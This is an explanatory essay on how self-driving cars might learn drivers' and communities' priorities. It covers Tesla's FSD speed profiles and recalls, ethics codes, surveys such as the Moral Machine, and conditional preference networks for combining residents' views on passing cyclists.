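Questioning every driver from scratch would be tedious, and many drivers presumably want similar things. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues designed an algorithm that sorts people into groups and learns one set of weights per group. People indicate which trajectory they prefer overall and which one better serves each value, such as safety. The answers about specific values let the algorithm learn what those values mean in practice while it learns how much each group cares about them.

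In the driving test, a car crosses a grid of roads and has to balance reaching its destination, respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps. The test used 28 simulated people, two for each of 14 different weightings. Over ten runs, the algorithm sorted them into four to six groups. On comparisons held back for testing, the group's weights agreed with the individual's choice about 91% of the time, compared with 77% for an earlier version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. A rival algorithm reached 89% but needed five to nine groups. The new algorithm was better at learning what counted as safe (88% agreement) than what counted as comfortable (75%).

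These are good results for an easy version of the problem. The simulated people made their choices by adding up weighted values, as the algorithm assumes, but human drivers may not. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues want future versions to handle priorities that change with context and to ask fewer questions. Basu and colleagues' results support the first aim, since the gap between how the students drove and how they wanted to be driven varied from task to task.

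Drivers could also state their priorities in words for a language model to interpret. The *CARE-Drive* experiment offers some support for this, since a written list of reasons changed how vision-language models dealt with a cyclist. But those were general human reasons, and the experiment did not test whether a model can follow one person's wishes over many trips. Most work on personalizing models from comparisons has been about generative AI, not driving.

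### Tesla and the rolling stop

Tesla has put this kind of menu into cars on public roads. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system drives while the driver supervises. In version 10.3 of the test software, drivers could choose Chill, Average or Assertive. Nuno Cristovao, writing for the website Not a Tesla App, reported that the choice changed following distance, acceleration and lane changes together. Chill left more distance and made fewer lane changes to gain speed. Average and Assertive allowed what InsideEVs called an illegal rolling stop, in which the car passes a stop sign without fully stopping.

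Tesla listed the conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The driver had to have the function switched on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility had to be good, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car made a full stop.

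Many human drivers do much the same at an empty intersection, and Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the function had caused. But the law clearly requires a stop at a stop sign, so the choice isn't left to the driver's priorities. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. The function had been in use for 15 months. The recall report gives the reason as a possible increase in collision risk, not a breach of traffic law.

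### Sloth to Mad Max

Later versions of FSD had profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a section of Tesla's owner's manual, also described a separate setting for how far the car could exceed the speed limit. In October 2025 Tesla added a slower profile, Sloth, and a faster one, Mad Max. According to the release notes on the website Tessie, *Version 2025.32.8.20*, drivers would now use the scroll wheel on the steering wheel to choose a profile instead of an exact speed margin, and more assertive profiles would have higher maximum speeds.

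Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that Tesla first defined all five profiles in the manual in January 2026. Tesla also made Sloth the default. The middle column below follows Tesla's definitions, and the right-hand column compares them with traffic law.

| Profile | What the car does | Where it meets the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit | Obeys the limit, but could impede faster traffic |
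| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible | The definition gives no maximum speed |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic | Traffic may be flowing above the limit |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often | The definition gives no maximum speed |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes | The definition gives no maximum speed, and users report speeding |

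The car bases its speed on the profile as well as posted limits, the speed of other vehicles and past data from other Teslas. Another edition of Tesla's manual describes a version of FSD without named profiles, in which the driver can set a fixed percentage above the detected limit. This setting is easy to compare with the law because any percentage above zero permits speeding.

Reports of speeding in Mad Max soon followed. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* relayed accounts of cars using FSD at 15 mph or more over the limit and missing stop signs. The headline goes too far, because NHTSA had opened its investigation of FSD earlier that month, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes. NHTSA responded to Mad Max by asking Tesla for more information. The agency also said that the human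 behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic law, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025).

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, sent to Tesla in December 2025 as part of its investigation, NHTSA listed red lights, driving on the wrong side, improper use of lanes and railroad crossings, but not speeding or the speed profiles. The agency did ask what warning the driver gets when FSD does something that may break the law. That is worth asking about speed profiles too, because Tesla decides what "Mad Max" means on a given road, and the driver who selects it is answerable for a speed they never specified.

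### How a stored preference goes wrong

The simulator study showed how software that learns from someone's driving can misread habits as preferences. Menu selections can be misread in the same way. Tesla's cars keep the last profile a driver selected for the next trip. Someone who picks Hurry because they are late on Monday will still be in Hurry on Saturday unless they change it, so data on profile use would overstate how many people want to hurry.

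A single setting also has to cover several priorities. In Tesla's list, higher speeds come with more lane changes, so a driver who wants to go fast but stay in one lane has no profile to choose. In October 2025 one owner complained to NHTSA about this kind of bundling in the Standard profile (*NHTSA ODI #11695916*, 2025, reposted by vindecoder.site). The previous version let the owner cap the car's speed at, for example, 10% above the limit. The new version removed the cap, and the owner found that the car often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it shows how combining settings can remove a cautious choice that a driver used to have.

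The preferences a car has stored may not be those of the people in it. Tesla links the speed profile to a driver profile, which works if each person selects their own before setting off. If someone borrows the car and doesn't, they get the owner's priorities. Passengers have no profile, though they may be the ones who feel sick or frightened. The evidence that people want more caution comes from people who were riding rather than driving.

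In a robotaxi, the priorities that should count are those of a passenger who may never use that car again. A few comparisons in an app might be enough to place the passenger in a group, but the passenger may have no influence over the behavior that matters most. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency has not yet decided whether to open the investigation the petition requests. NHTSA's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), attributes the alleged speeding to the automated driving system and mentions no choice by a passenger.

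## Learning what a community expects

A driver's answers can't settle how much room a car should leave a cyclist, because the cyclist and everyone else on the road have a stake in it too. To learn what a community expects, engineers can consult official ethics codes, interview experts, run mass surveys, or convene small panels whose members discuss a question before answering it. The codes have the most authority, but turning them into something a planner can calculate with takes a lot of work. Surveys produce numbers, but what those numbers mean depends heavily on the questions.

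### Official ethics codes

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to write one of the first codes of this kind. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the consumer federation. The group, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), agreed on 20 rules.

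The European Commission set up a group of 14 experts, led by Jean-François Bonnefon and Filippo Santoni de Sio. The group made 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), after a workshop with researchers, policymakers, associations and industry.

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), better known as ISO 39003, lists matters a manufacturer should consider, and the manufacturer can certify itself against the list. It applies only to cars that can drive themselves on every kind of road and in all conditions, so it doesn't cover a robotaxi that works only in certain cities.

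| | Germany | EU | ISO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | License automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. Drive defensively, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | Put no category of road user at more risk than a benchmark based on conventional driving | Names the protection of other road users as a topic, but requires no particular outcome |
| Breaking traffic rules | None of the 20 rules covers it | Safety may justify it, but comfort and efficiency can't | Has headings for exceptions, violations and deviations, but requires no particular outcome |
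| Personal characteristics | In an unavoidable accident, make no distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | Cars may behave differently around vulnerable groups such as cyclists | Requires no particular outcome |

The German and European positions on personal characteristics conflict less than they seem to. The German ban applies once an accident is unavoidable, while the European recommendation is about everyday risk. A car that leaves extra room for every cyclist complies with both. A car that recognizes a child on a bicycle and leaves more room than it would for an adult also seems to comply. It distinguishes by age, but it does so before any accident is unavoidable, and both groups want cars to take special care around vulnerable people. Neither group specifies how much extra room to leave.

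The EU group's standard on risk is stricter than a promise that self-driving cars will save lives on average. It applies to each new model and each software update, and the group doesn't let environmental benefits or reduced congestion make up for added physical harm. Under this standard, Tesla would have to show that its Mad Max speed profile leaves pedestrians and cyclists no worse off than the benchmark, even if the rest of the system makes them safer.

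The EU group treats traffic rules as a means to safety. Where a rule gets in the way of safety, the group suggests that policymakers change the rule, have the car hand the decision to a human, or let the car break the rule if it can explain why and a court can judge the explanation afterwards. It gives the example of a car mounting the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. A passenger's wish to arrive on time would not justify breaking a rule.

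### Turning a clause into a parameter

The EU group's fifth recommendation shows how much an engineer still has to decide after reading a code. In it, the group asks researchers to find out which road users suffer a disproportionate share of harm for the time they spend on the road, and suggests that manufacturers calibrate their cars to reduce "strong disparities". The group uses cyclists as an example. An engineer might have to turn this into the smallest gap, in metres, that a car may leave when it passes a cyclist.

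The engineer needs to know how large the disparity is. Suppose cyclists account for 4% of the hours spent on the road and 12% of the deaths. Their share of the deaths is then three times their share of the exposure. The group's example measures exposure in hours, but safety statistics more often use distance. If cyclists average 15 km/h and everybody else averages 45 km/h, cyclists cover only about 1.4% of the total distance, and the same deaths give a ratio of almost 9. These figures are invented, but engineers do have to choose between hours and kilometres, and the choice changes how urgent the problem looks.

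Somebody then has to set a target for the ratio, since a "strong" disparity could mean any ratio above 1 or only a ratio above 3. Widening the gap is one way to reduce the ratio, but cars could also pass more slowly or less often. The same gap feels very different to a cyclist at 30 km/h and at 80 km/h, so the parameter probably has to be a table of gaps for different speeds. The engineer must also allow for sensor error and decide how long the car should wait behind a cyclist when the required gap isn't available. Waiting longer delays the driver and may make the cyclist uncomfortable about being followed.

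A bad choice would be slow to show up in crash statistics. The EU group warns that conclusive figures on deaths and injuries from automated driving could take decades to collect, and it recommends recording near-collisions as well. That would help, but someone has to define how close counts as a near-collision.

Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found the EU recommendations too ambiguous to apply directly. The group, made up of philosophers and engineers in Milan, proposed going through a car's functions one at a time and working out which recommendations apply to each. They expect the procedure to give moral judgment some structure, not to replace it. Their examples concern personal autonomy, explainability and privacy, so someone else would have to apply the procedure to the passing gap.

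### What experts think a car should consider

Expert interviews are a better source of reasons for a number than of the number itself. For their 2025 study, Suryana and colleagues approached 35 specialists, first through their professional networks and then through referrals. The 18 who took part worked in fields such as motion planning, traffic psychology, ethics and law. According to the participant list, all were based in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom or Israel.

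Ten of the thirteen kinds of reason from the interviews could apply to any self-driving car: safety, traffic law, social legitimacy, local norms, fairness, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance, the environment, and clear interaction with other people. The other three were about keeping constant watch on the road, handing control back to the driver, and not relying on the driver to stay alert.

After these general questions, the researchers showed the experts a video. In it, a car is taking its passenger to an important meeting and will arrive on time only if it keeps up its speed. It comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. A double solid yellow line forbids overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty.

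They asked the experts what they thought would happen next and avoided asking outright what should happen, though some volunteered an opinion. Only one said the car should stay behind the cyclist, but since the experts weren't asked this directly, it doesn't mean that the other 17 all thought the car should pass.

Some experts expected the car to stay behind the cyclist because crossing the line could be dangerous. Others thought that following slowly would disrupt traffic and create other risks, or make the cyclist uneasy. Several predicted that the driver would lose patience, take over and pass, in which case having the car stay behind would achieve little.

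The researchers drew three principles from these answers. Safety always comes first. Obeying the law is the default, but carefully limited departures may be justified when a more important value requires them. Where strict compliance would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the car should do what is practical, provided it stays fully safe.

The third principle contradicts the EU group, which rules out comfort and efficiency as grounds for breaking a traffic rule. An engineer who followed the experts could program the car to cross into the empty lane, while one who followed the EU group would keep it behind the cyclist unless staying there was unsafe. The EU position seems the better default for a fleet, because an expert imagines crossing the line on one empty road, but the software would have to judge thousands of roads, including some that look empty and aren't.

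The interviews don't supply weights either. The researchers also had the experts rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker, but left the results for a later paper. An engineer therefore learns that safety outranks comfort, but not how much discomfort is justified to avoid a given delay when both choices are reasonably safe.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect the public's views was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes how it worked and the dispute that followed. Each visitor judged 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car was bound to kill somebody. For instance, the visitor might have to choose whether the car stayed on course and killed a child or swerved and killed two women.

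In 2018 Awad and colleagues reported on almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. They expressed each preference as a difference in the probability of being spared. The difference for age was 0.49, meaning a young character was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an old one, averaged over everything else that varied. Only the preferences for people over pets (0.58) and for more lives over fewer (0.51) were stronger. Participants also favored people who were crossing legally and people of higher social status (0.35 each). They had weaker preferences for fit people (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.10) and not swerving (0.06).

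The answers also varied by region. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries: a Western one in North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one in the Far East, and a Southern one in Latin America and countries with French influence. Participants in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to youth. The preference for high-status people correlated with a country's economic inequality. Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers should at least know about such differences.

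An engineer could not have encoded these results unchanged. The German commission had prohibited distinctions by age and gender the year before, and favoring people of high status would be a bad guideline even though it was a popular preference.

The design of the experiment may also have produced some of the preferences. The psychologists Bigman and Gray repeated the choice between children and elderly people with 2,352 participants. When participants had to choose one group, 96.1% wanted the car to save the children. When they could also ask for a car that treated both groups equally, 22.2% chose the children and 77.3% chose equality. The equality option was the only one that didn't mention killing, so some participants may have thought it would save everyone. Bigman and Gray corrected this in a second study, and 61.1% still chose equality.

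Awad and colleagues replied that they had let more than half a million visitors adjust their own results with sliders, and that the strongest preferences had remained. Paulo and colleagues suspect that visitors were reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. They also point out that "equality" is ambiguous, since it could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random.

The more serious problem for ordinary driving is that visitors knew exactly who would die after each choice. A real car can only estimate the probabilities, and it can usually slow down long before anyone is in danger. Critics of such thought experiments argue that the answers aren't reliable because people learned their moral intuitions in very different circumstances.

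In 2019, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues tested more realistic conditions by asking people to judge a car's behavior under risk, where probabilities are known, and under uncertainty, where they are not. People preferred a default response, tending to accept a car that stayed in its lane and braked even when swerving had the lower expected harm. This finding is more useful to an engineer because it suggests that people value a predictable response when nobody can be sure of the outcome. But the experiments concerned emergencies, so they have little bearing on routine decisions such as how to pass a cyclist.

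Defenders of the Moral Machine argue that although a single answer to an unrealistic dilemma means little, a consistent difference between the answers to two similar dilemmas shows that people care about whatever distinguishes them. The philosopher John Harris called the project "useless" and compared it to deciding by popular preference whether the world is flat. Bonnefon, who worked on both the experiment and the EU report, answered that nobody had meant the poll to settle what cars ought to do. He thought it unfortunate that citizens had no chance to express their preferences to the German commission, especially where its experts disagreed. Paulo and colleagues add that research has not shown professional philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than other people's.

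This is a good argument for asking the public but a weaker one for using these particular answers, because visitors to the website could not choose to have the car slow down, wait or leave more room, and such choices make up most of ordinary driving.

### Asking the public about ordinary driving

In a British project reported in *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) asked about situations closer to these. They wanted material for an ethical goal function, a formula that scores driving by weighted values taken from society. They described a self-driving bus in a city and asked people to rate their agreement with 30 statements about it from 0 to 10. Most of the 1,502 responses they analysed came from people they had recruited through Facebook.

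| What the bus should do | Mean agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Not cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph | 7.68 |
| Cross double white lines to avoid a pedestrian who has stepped into the road | 7.32 |
| Take emergency action for a pedestrian, even at some risk to its passengers | 6.96 |
| Put its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| Take more risks to make up time lost in a traffic jam | 3.39 |

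The answers about double white lines are the most useful for a planner because they separate two reasons for breaking the same rule. Respondents would mostly allow a car to cross the lines to prevent a collision and mostly refuse to let it cross to save time, which is close to the EU group's position.

They were also less willing to cross the line than many of the Delft experts, but the cases differed. The British statement was about a bus holding up traffic, and the cyclist was riding fairly fast, at 14 mph. One of the Delft experts noted that UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so the bus would clearly have been breaking the rule. Even so, the difference is a reason not to assume that experts' views match the public's.

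Reed and colleagues also tried to reduce the answers to eight general factors, including legality, safety and cost. They assigned most statements a positive or negative weight for one or more factors and averaged the results. Legality scored surprisingly low because respondents had favored breaking rules to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass. But the same people had strongly opposed breaking rules to overtake a cyclist, so a single weight for legality does not show that their answers depended on the reason for breaking the rule.

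Discussion brings out such conditions more clearly. The researchers held two workshops in London, each roughly three hours long, with 15 people in total. The workshops were the part of the project most like a citizen panel, because participants received information in stages and heard one another's views before settling on their own. They considered a bus on its way to the theatre that gets stuck at a busy junction and edges into oncoming traffic to stay on schedule.

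Both groups were uncomfortable with a bus that took risks to save time, but several people accepted that it would never leave unless it edged out. One had recently been on a bus whose driver did that, and another said it mattered that the bus moved slowly. Participants also wanted the bus to always obey the rules of the road, until one of them thought of a traffic light stuck on red.

Answers like these are more useful to an engineer than an average of 3.39 because they show when a preference applies. A planner could use a statement such as "if the junction is blocked, edging out slowly is better than waiting". But 15 people can't represent a city. Nine others accepted an invitation but didn't come, and people who give up an evening to discuss self-driving buses are probably not typical. Using more panels would also require a voting rule or some other method to combine their conclusions.

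Most workshop participants who discussed ambulances didn't want the bus to enter a crossing on red to let one through, while survey respondents tended to put the emergency first. Reed and colleagues think people may have understood the scenarios differently. They suggest showing participants simulated driving and asking whether it is acceptable, much as researchers ask drivers to compare trajectories. That seems the most promising way to turn public opinion into a parameter, because people may not know what they think of a 1.2-metre gap until they have seen one.

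### Local customs and dangerous habits

Driving customs can differ even where the law is the same. A workshop participant said that a bus in London needs to drive aggressively and that nobody would want it to take the same risks in the countryside. One of the Delft experts thought cars should adapt to local expectations about who yields and how people use lanes. ISO wants driving policies to reflect the ethical beliefs of humanity in general, subject to "local specific nuances", but it leaves manufacturers to find out what those nuances are.

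Recordings of traffic can help, but they show only what local drivers do, which is not always what the community expects. If most cars on a road pass cyclists closely, an engineer would also have to ask cyclists what they expect.

A custom is worth encoding if it helps people coordinate where the law leaves the choice open, without shifting risk onto others. Suppose everyone on a street narrowed by parked cars expects the driver with a space on their side to pull in. A self-driving car that follows this custom is easy to predict. If it stops in the middle of the road to wait for instructions, it gets in other drivers' way and may be a hazard.

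Ignoring the rules at a roundabout fails this test because the law is clear, however many local drivers do it. The close pass is harder to rule out, because it may arguably be legal where the law requires only a "safe distance". The EU group's first recommendation doesn't clearly exclude it either, since a car that passes as closely as everybody else may leave cyclists no worse off than conventional driving does. The fifth recommendation helps more because it treats cyclists' existing share of the harm as something to reduce.

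Some customs combine a useful signal with a dangerous habit, and the software can copy the signal without the habit. A London driver who edges out of a junction signals to other drivers an intention to go, but may also force them to brake hard. A planner could make the car creep forward as a local driver would, but enter the traffic only when the gap meets the planner's own standard.

Speeding with the flow of traffic is harder to classify. The expert who wanted cars to obey the rules at roundabouts also thought they should depart from the posted limit to match the prevailing speed if keeping rigidly to the limit would increase the risk. The EU group's principles leave room for this argument because it concerns safety, but they would require evidence from the road in question. The safest course for an engineer is to have cars keep to the limit by default and to give the authorities data on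 where this causes danger, so that they can decide whether to change the limit. If the fleet copied the local speed, it would add fast cars to the traffic that other drivers are trying to match, and make the habit of speeding harder to break.

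## Writing priorities down as conditional preferences

Many wishes about driving come with conditions. Some of the London workshop participants accepted a bus edging into traffic, but only because it would otherwise never leave the junction. A resident might want cars to pass cyclists promptly, but only if they leave plenty of room. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records such wishes in a form that software can calculate with. It consists of statements of the form "if this holds, I prefer x to y, all else equal", and it needs no scores or percentages. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) describe it in *CP-nets* as a format for ordinary users, who may be able to give little more than simple rankings.

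### Features, parents and preference tables

A CP-net describes each outcome by giving every feature one value from a short list. The eight ways of passing a cyclist combine three features: the gap (wide or narrow), the timing (pass now, or hold back and pass later) and the speed (slow or brisk).

For each feature, the person names any other features, called its parents, that affect what they want from it. For example, if someone's wishes about timing depend on the gap, the gap is a parent of timing. The person then fills in a preference table with one row for each combination of the parents' values. Each row ranks the feature's own values. A feature without parents has a table with one row.

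In a diagram of the net, arrows run from parents to the features that depend on them. A net is acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Boutilier and colleagues proved that every acyclic net is consistent, meaning that at least one complete ranking of the outcomes agrees with every row. A net with a loop may have no such ranking.

Each row applies only when all else is equal, so "wide over narrow" compares two passes that differ only in the gap. It doesn't mean that a brisk pass with a wide gap is better than a slow pass with a narrow one.

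Software compares outcomes that differ in several features by using worsening flips. A worsening flip changes one feature to a value that its table ranks lower and leaves the other features unchanged. One outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects them in either direction, the net doesn't rank the pair, so the result is a partial order.

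This format takes far fewer questions than comparing every pair of outcomes. Ten features with two values each produce 1,024 outcomes and more than half a million pairs. If no feature has more than one parent, an acyclic net covers the outcomes with fewer than 20 rows.

### The cyclist case as two nets

Suppose that the community and the driver have these preferences:

| Feature | Community | Driver |
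| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | Wide over narrow | Wide over narrow |
| Speed | Slow over brisk | Brisk over slow |
| Timing | If the gap is wide, now over hold back. If it is narrow, hold back over now | Now over hold back |

Leaving speed aside, the community's order takes three steps to work out. With a wide gap, passing now is better than holding back. If the car holds back either way, a wide gap is better than a narrow one. And with a narrow gap, holding back is better than passing now. Put together, this gives:

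wide-now > wide-hold > narrow-hold > narrow-now

These three statements completely rank the four combinations. Boutilier and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find the same pattern in a net about dinner, where the choice of wine depends on the soup.

Adding speed makes the order partial, so the community's net ranks only 22 of the 28 pairs of complete outcomes. For example, it doesn't rank a brisk pass now against a slow pass later, both with a wide gap, because one has better timing and the other has better speed.

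The driver's net has no arrows and ranks only 19 pairs. Among the combinations of gap and timing, it ranks wide-now first and narrow-hold last, but it doesn't rank wide-hold against narrow-now.

On an open road, the community and the driver would both ideally have the car pass now with a wide gap, but the community wants it to pass slowly and the driver wants it to pass briskly. They disagree more on a road so narrow that the car can never leave a wide gap. There the community wants the car to hold back and then pass slowly, while the driver still wants it to pass briskly now.

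The driver's net is least helpful when a lorry is coming the other way. The car must leave a narrow gap if it passes now, but can leave a wide one if it waits for the lorry to go by. The community's net ranks waiting higher. The driver's net doesn't rank the two options, although an impatient driver probably cares about this choice most.

Asking more questions about single features would not solve this problem. A driver can consistently prefer a wide gap to a narrow one in every case, and passing now to waiting, but still rather pass now with a narrow gap than wait for a wide one. The driver's preferences about single features already fill every row of the tables, and those rows don't settle this comparison, so no CP-net with these features can express it. Loreggia and colleagues noted in 2017, when they proposed CP-nets for modelling ethics, that the format cannot represent some orderings.

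### Finding the best outcome and comparing two

Software can find the best outcome of an acyclic net by going through the features once, parents first, and giving each its top value. For the community, it sets the gap to wide and the speed to slow, then looks up timing in the row for a wide gap and sets it to now. If the road rules out a wide gap, it sets the gap to narrow and chooses the other values in the same way. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features.

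Comparing two outcomes can take far longer, because the software has to find a chain of flips between them. In the community's net, it takes three flips to get from the best outcome to a later pass that is brisk and narrow: hold back, narrow the gap, and speed up. With 30 two-valued features there are more than a billion outcomes, and a chain may have to change a feature and later change it back. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) states that the comparison is NP-hard in general, even for acyclic nets, so no known method is fast in every case. Loreggia and colleagues worried that a machine with two terrible options and very little time might not get its answer soon enough.

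I doubt that this matters much for everyday passing, so a planner can work around it.

The cyclist nets have only eight outcomes, so engineers can work out every comparison in advance. For larger nets, Boutilier and colleagues showed that software can quickly sort a list of candidates into an order that never contradicts the net, so the net ranks no other candidate above the first. But the software also has to order pairs that the net leaves unranked, and their order isn't evidence of what the person wants. In the lorry case, the driver's list could start with either waiting or squeezing past, depending on how the programmer broke the tie.

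### Combining the nets of many residents

So far the community has had a single net, but its residents will disagree. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each fill in the tables. Carla prefers a narrow gap because she worries about cars straying into the oncoming lane.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap | Wide | Wide | Narrow | Wide |
| Speed | Brisk | Slow | Slow | Slow |
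| Timing if the gap is wide | Now | Hold back | Now | Now |
| Timing if the gap is narrow | Hold back | Hold back | Now | Hold back |
| Favourite outcome | Wide, now, brisk | Wide, hold back, slow | Narrow, now, slow | Wide, now, slow |

In feature-by-feature majority voting, residents vote on parent features before the features that depend on them. Ann, Ben and Carla choose a wide gap, then vote on timing given a wide gap, and also vote on speed. If they vote on every row, including timing with a narrow gap, they get a whole net as well as a winning outcome. In this example, the net is the same as the community net from the cyclist case. A planner needs the whole net because the road may be too narrow for the winning outcome.

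The winning outcome is no resident's favourite. That seems acceptable in this example, since each resident gets their way on two of the three features, but it would be misleading to tell residents that they had chosen this way of passing.

Voting can also go wrong when residents' wishes have different structures. *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that voting feature by feature can lead to paradoxes, which a shared set of arrows avoids. Even with shared arrows, though, the winner can be nobody's favourite, and this would also happen if all three residents had unconditional preferences.

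The method also needs a single order of features that places each feature after its parents, the features it depends on, for everybody. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) call this condition O-legality in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*. If Ann's preferred timing depends on the gap while a neighbour's preferred gap depends on the timing, no order meets the condition for both of them.

A more serious problem for traffic is that every vote counts the same. On a street with 90 drivers and 10 cyclists, the drivers could outvote the cyclists and choose narrow gaps, even though the cyclists are the ones at risk. To protect cyclists from this, a city has to set a minimum gap before the vote.

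### How good a combined net can be

One way researchers judge a combined net is to count its disagreements with residents over swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. The cyclist case has 12 swaps. The majority net differs from Ann's preferences on four of them, Ben's on two and Carla's on six, for a total of 12 disagreements. No net can have a lower total, because the majority choice has the fewest disagreements on each swap. If the community adopted one resident's net instead, Ben's would have the lowest total, at 14.

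Majority voting on every row becomes impractical when residents' preferences depend on many different features. Suppose 21 residents each make timing depend on a different feature, such as the gap, the rain or whether school has just finished. Their timing tables have 42 rows in total, but the best combined table may need a row for every combination of the 21 features, about 2.1 million in all.

*Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (Ali, Yang and Zilles, 2023) studies shortcuts for such cases. The simplest is to copy, for each feature, the resident's table that disagrees least with all the others. This always produces fewer than twice the minimum number of disagreements, but no method that only copies tables can guarantee a better ratio in general. An improved method in the paper works out the best possible table for each set of parents that some resident uses,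 then keeps the best of these tables. It never produces more disagreements than copying, and in one family of cases it finds the optimum while copying produces at least 50% more disagreements.

But in the 2025 paper, Ali and colleagues proved that for simple nets, where no feature has more than one parent, copying produces at most a third more disagreements than the minimum. All the cyclist nets above meet this condition, and copying table by table happens to find the optimum for Ann, Ben and Carla.

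A small example reaches the limit of one third. One resident always wants the car to pass now, a second wants this only if the gap is wide, and a third only if the speed is slow. The majority table for timing has the car pass now unless the gap is narrow and the speed is brisk. This table disagrees with the residents on three swaps in total, while each resident's own table disagrees on four, which is one third more.

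A neighbourhood that votes on three features doesn't need these shortcuts, because its largest possible table has four rows. They become useful when a city wants to include dozens of features. A weakness of both the shortcuts and the vote itself is that a swap that could injure a cyclist counts no more than one that delays a driver by a few seconds.

### Judging when a rule may be broken

In an ordinary CP-net, every feature is something a person has preferences about. But a car doesn't choose whether the line on the road is solid, and people often consider the consequences before they decide whether an exception to a rule is acceptable. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, extended CP-nets to cover such judgements. Their SEP-nets (for scenario, evaluation and preference) have three kinds of variable:

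- Scenario variables describe the situation, and nobody has to state a preference about them.
- Evaluation variables hold a person's estimates of the consequences, such as how much worse off other people would be.
- Preference variables work as they do in a CP-net, and can depend on both of the other kinds.

An arrow straight from the scenario to the preference represents a quick judgement by rule, while a path through the evaluations represents slower deliberation. The net never compares outcomes from different scenarios, which makes sense because a car can't choose whether the road is wet or dry.

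The researchers tested the idea on the rule against cutting in line. In 2020 they recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in line at a deli, a single-person bathroom or an airport security check. Across the three places, the study used 25 reasons someone might want to skip the line. For example, one deli customer had dropped a soup spoon and needed another, and one airport passenger had a flight in three hours.

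Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable in each case. They also estimated how much better or worse off it would leave the person cutting in, people at different points in the line, and the line as a whole. They then said what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same. Half the participants gave their estimates before their judgements and half gave them after, but the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases.

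No simple rule explained the answers. For example, participants split roughly 60–40 on the case of a passenger whose flight left in 20 minutes. Their judgements were most closely related to their estimates of what would happen if everyone did the same. The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect. However, the researchers used hundreds of statistical tests with a 5% threshold to decide which arrows to draw in their net, so some of the arrows may be due to chance.

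They then used the net to predict individual answers. The better of their two versions was right 78.7% of the time, the same as XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method. Awad and colleagues describe their approach as more accurate than competing methods, but its lead over XGBoost on a combined measure of errors was 0.002, far less than the variation between test runs. They also ran the competing methods on default settings. The result is still useful because it suggests that a model can be readable without being less accurate. But the predictions relied on each participant's own estimates of the consequences, which a car would have to get from another source.

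The study's approach carries over fairly naturally to a car stuck behind a cyclist at a double solid line, although nobody in the study judged any driving. The scenario would include the line, the cyclist's speed and the view ahead. The evaluations would include the risk to oncoming traffic, the cyclist's discomfort and the effect of every car doing the same. That last effect is hypothetical for a human driver, but a manufacturer can come close to producing it with a software update.

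If people judge cars as they judged line-cutters, the driver's hurry would matter little to them. The British bus survey is consistent with this, since respondents mostly opposed taking more risks to make up lost time. But a car that crosses a road marking can kill someone, whereas a line-cutter usually delays other people by a few minutes, so engineers would need to repeat the line-cutting study with traffic before relying on it.

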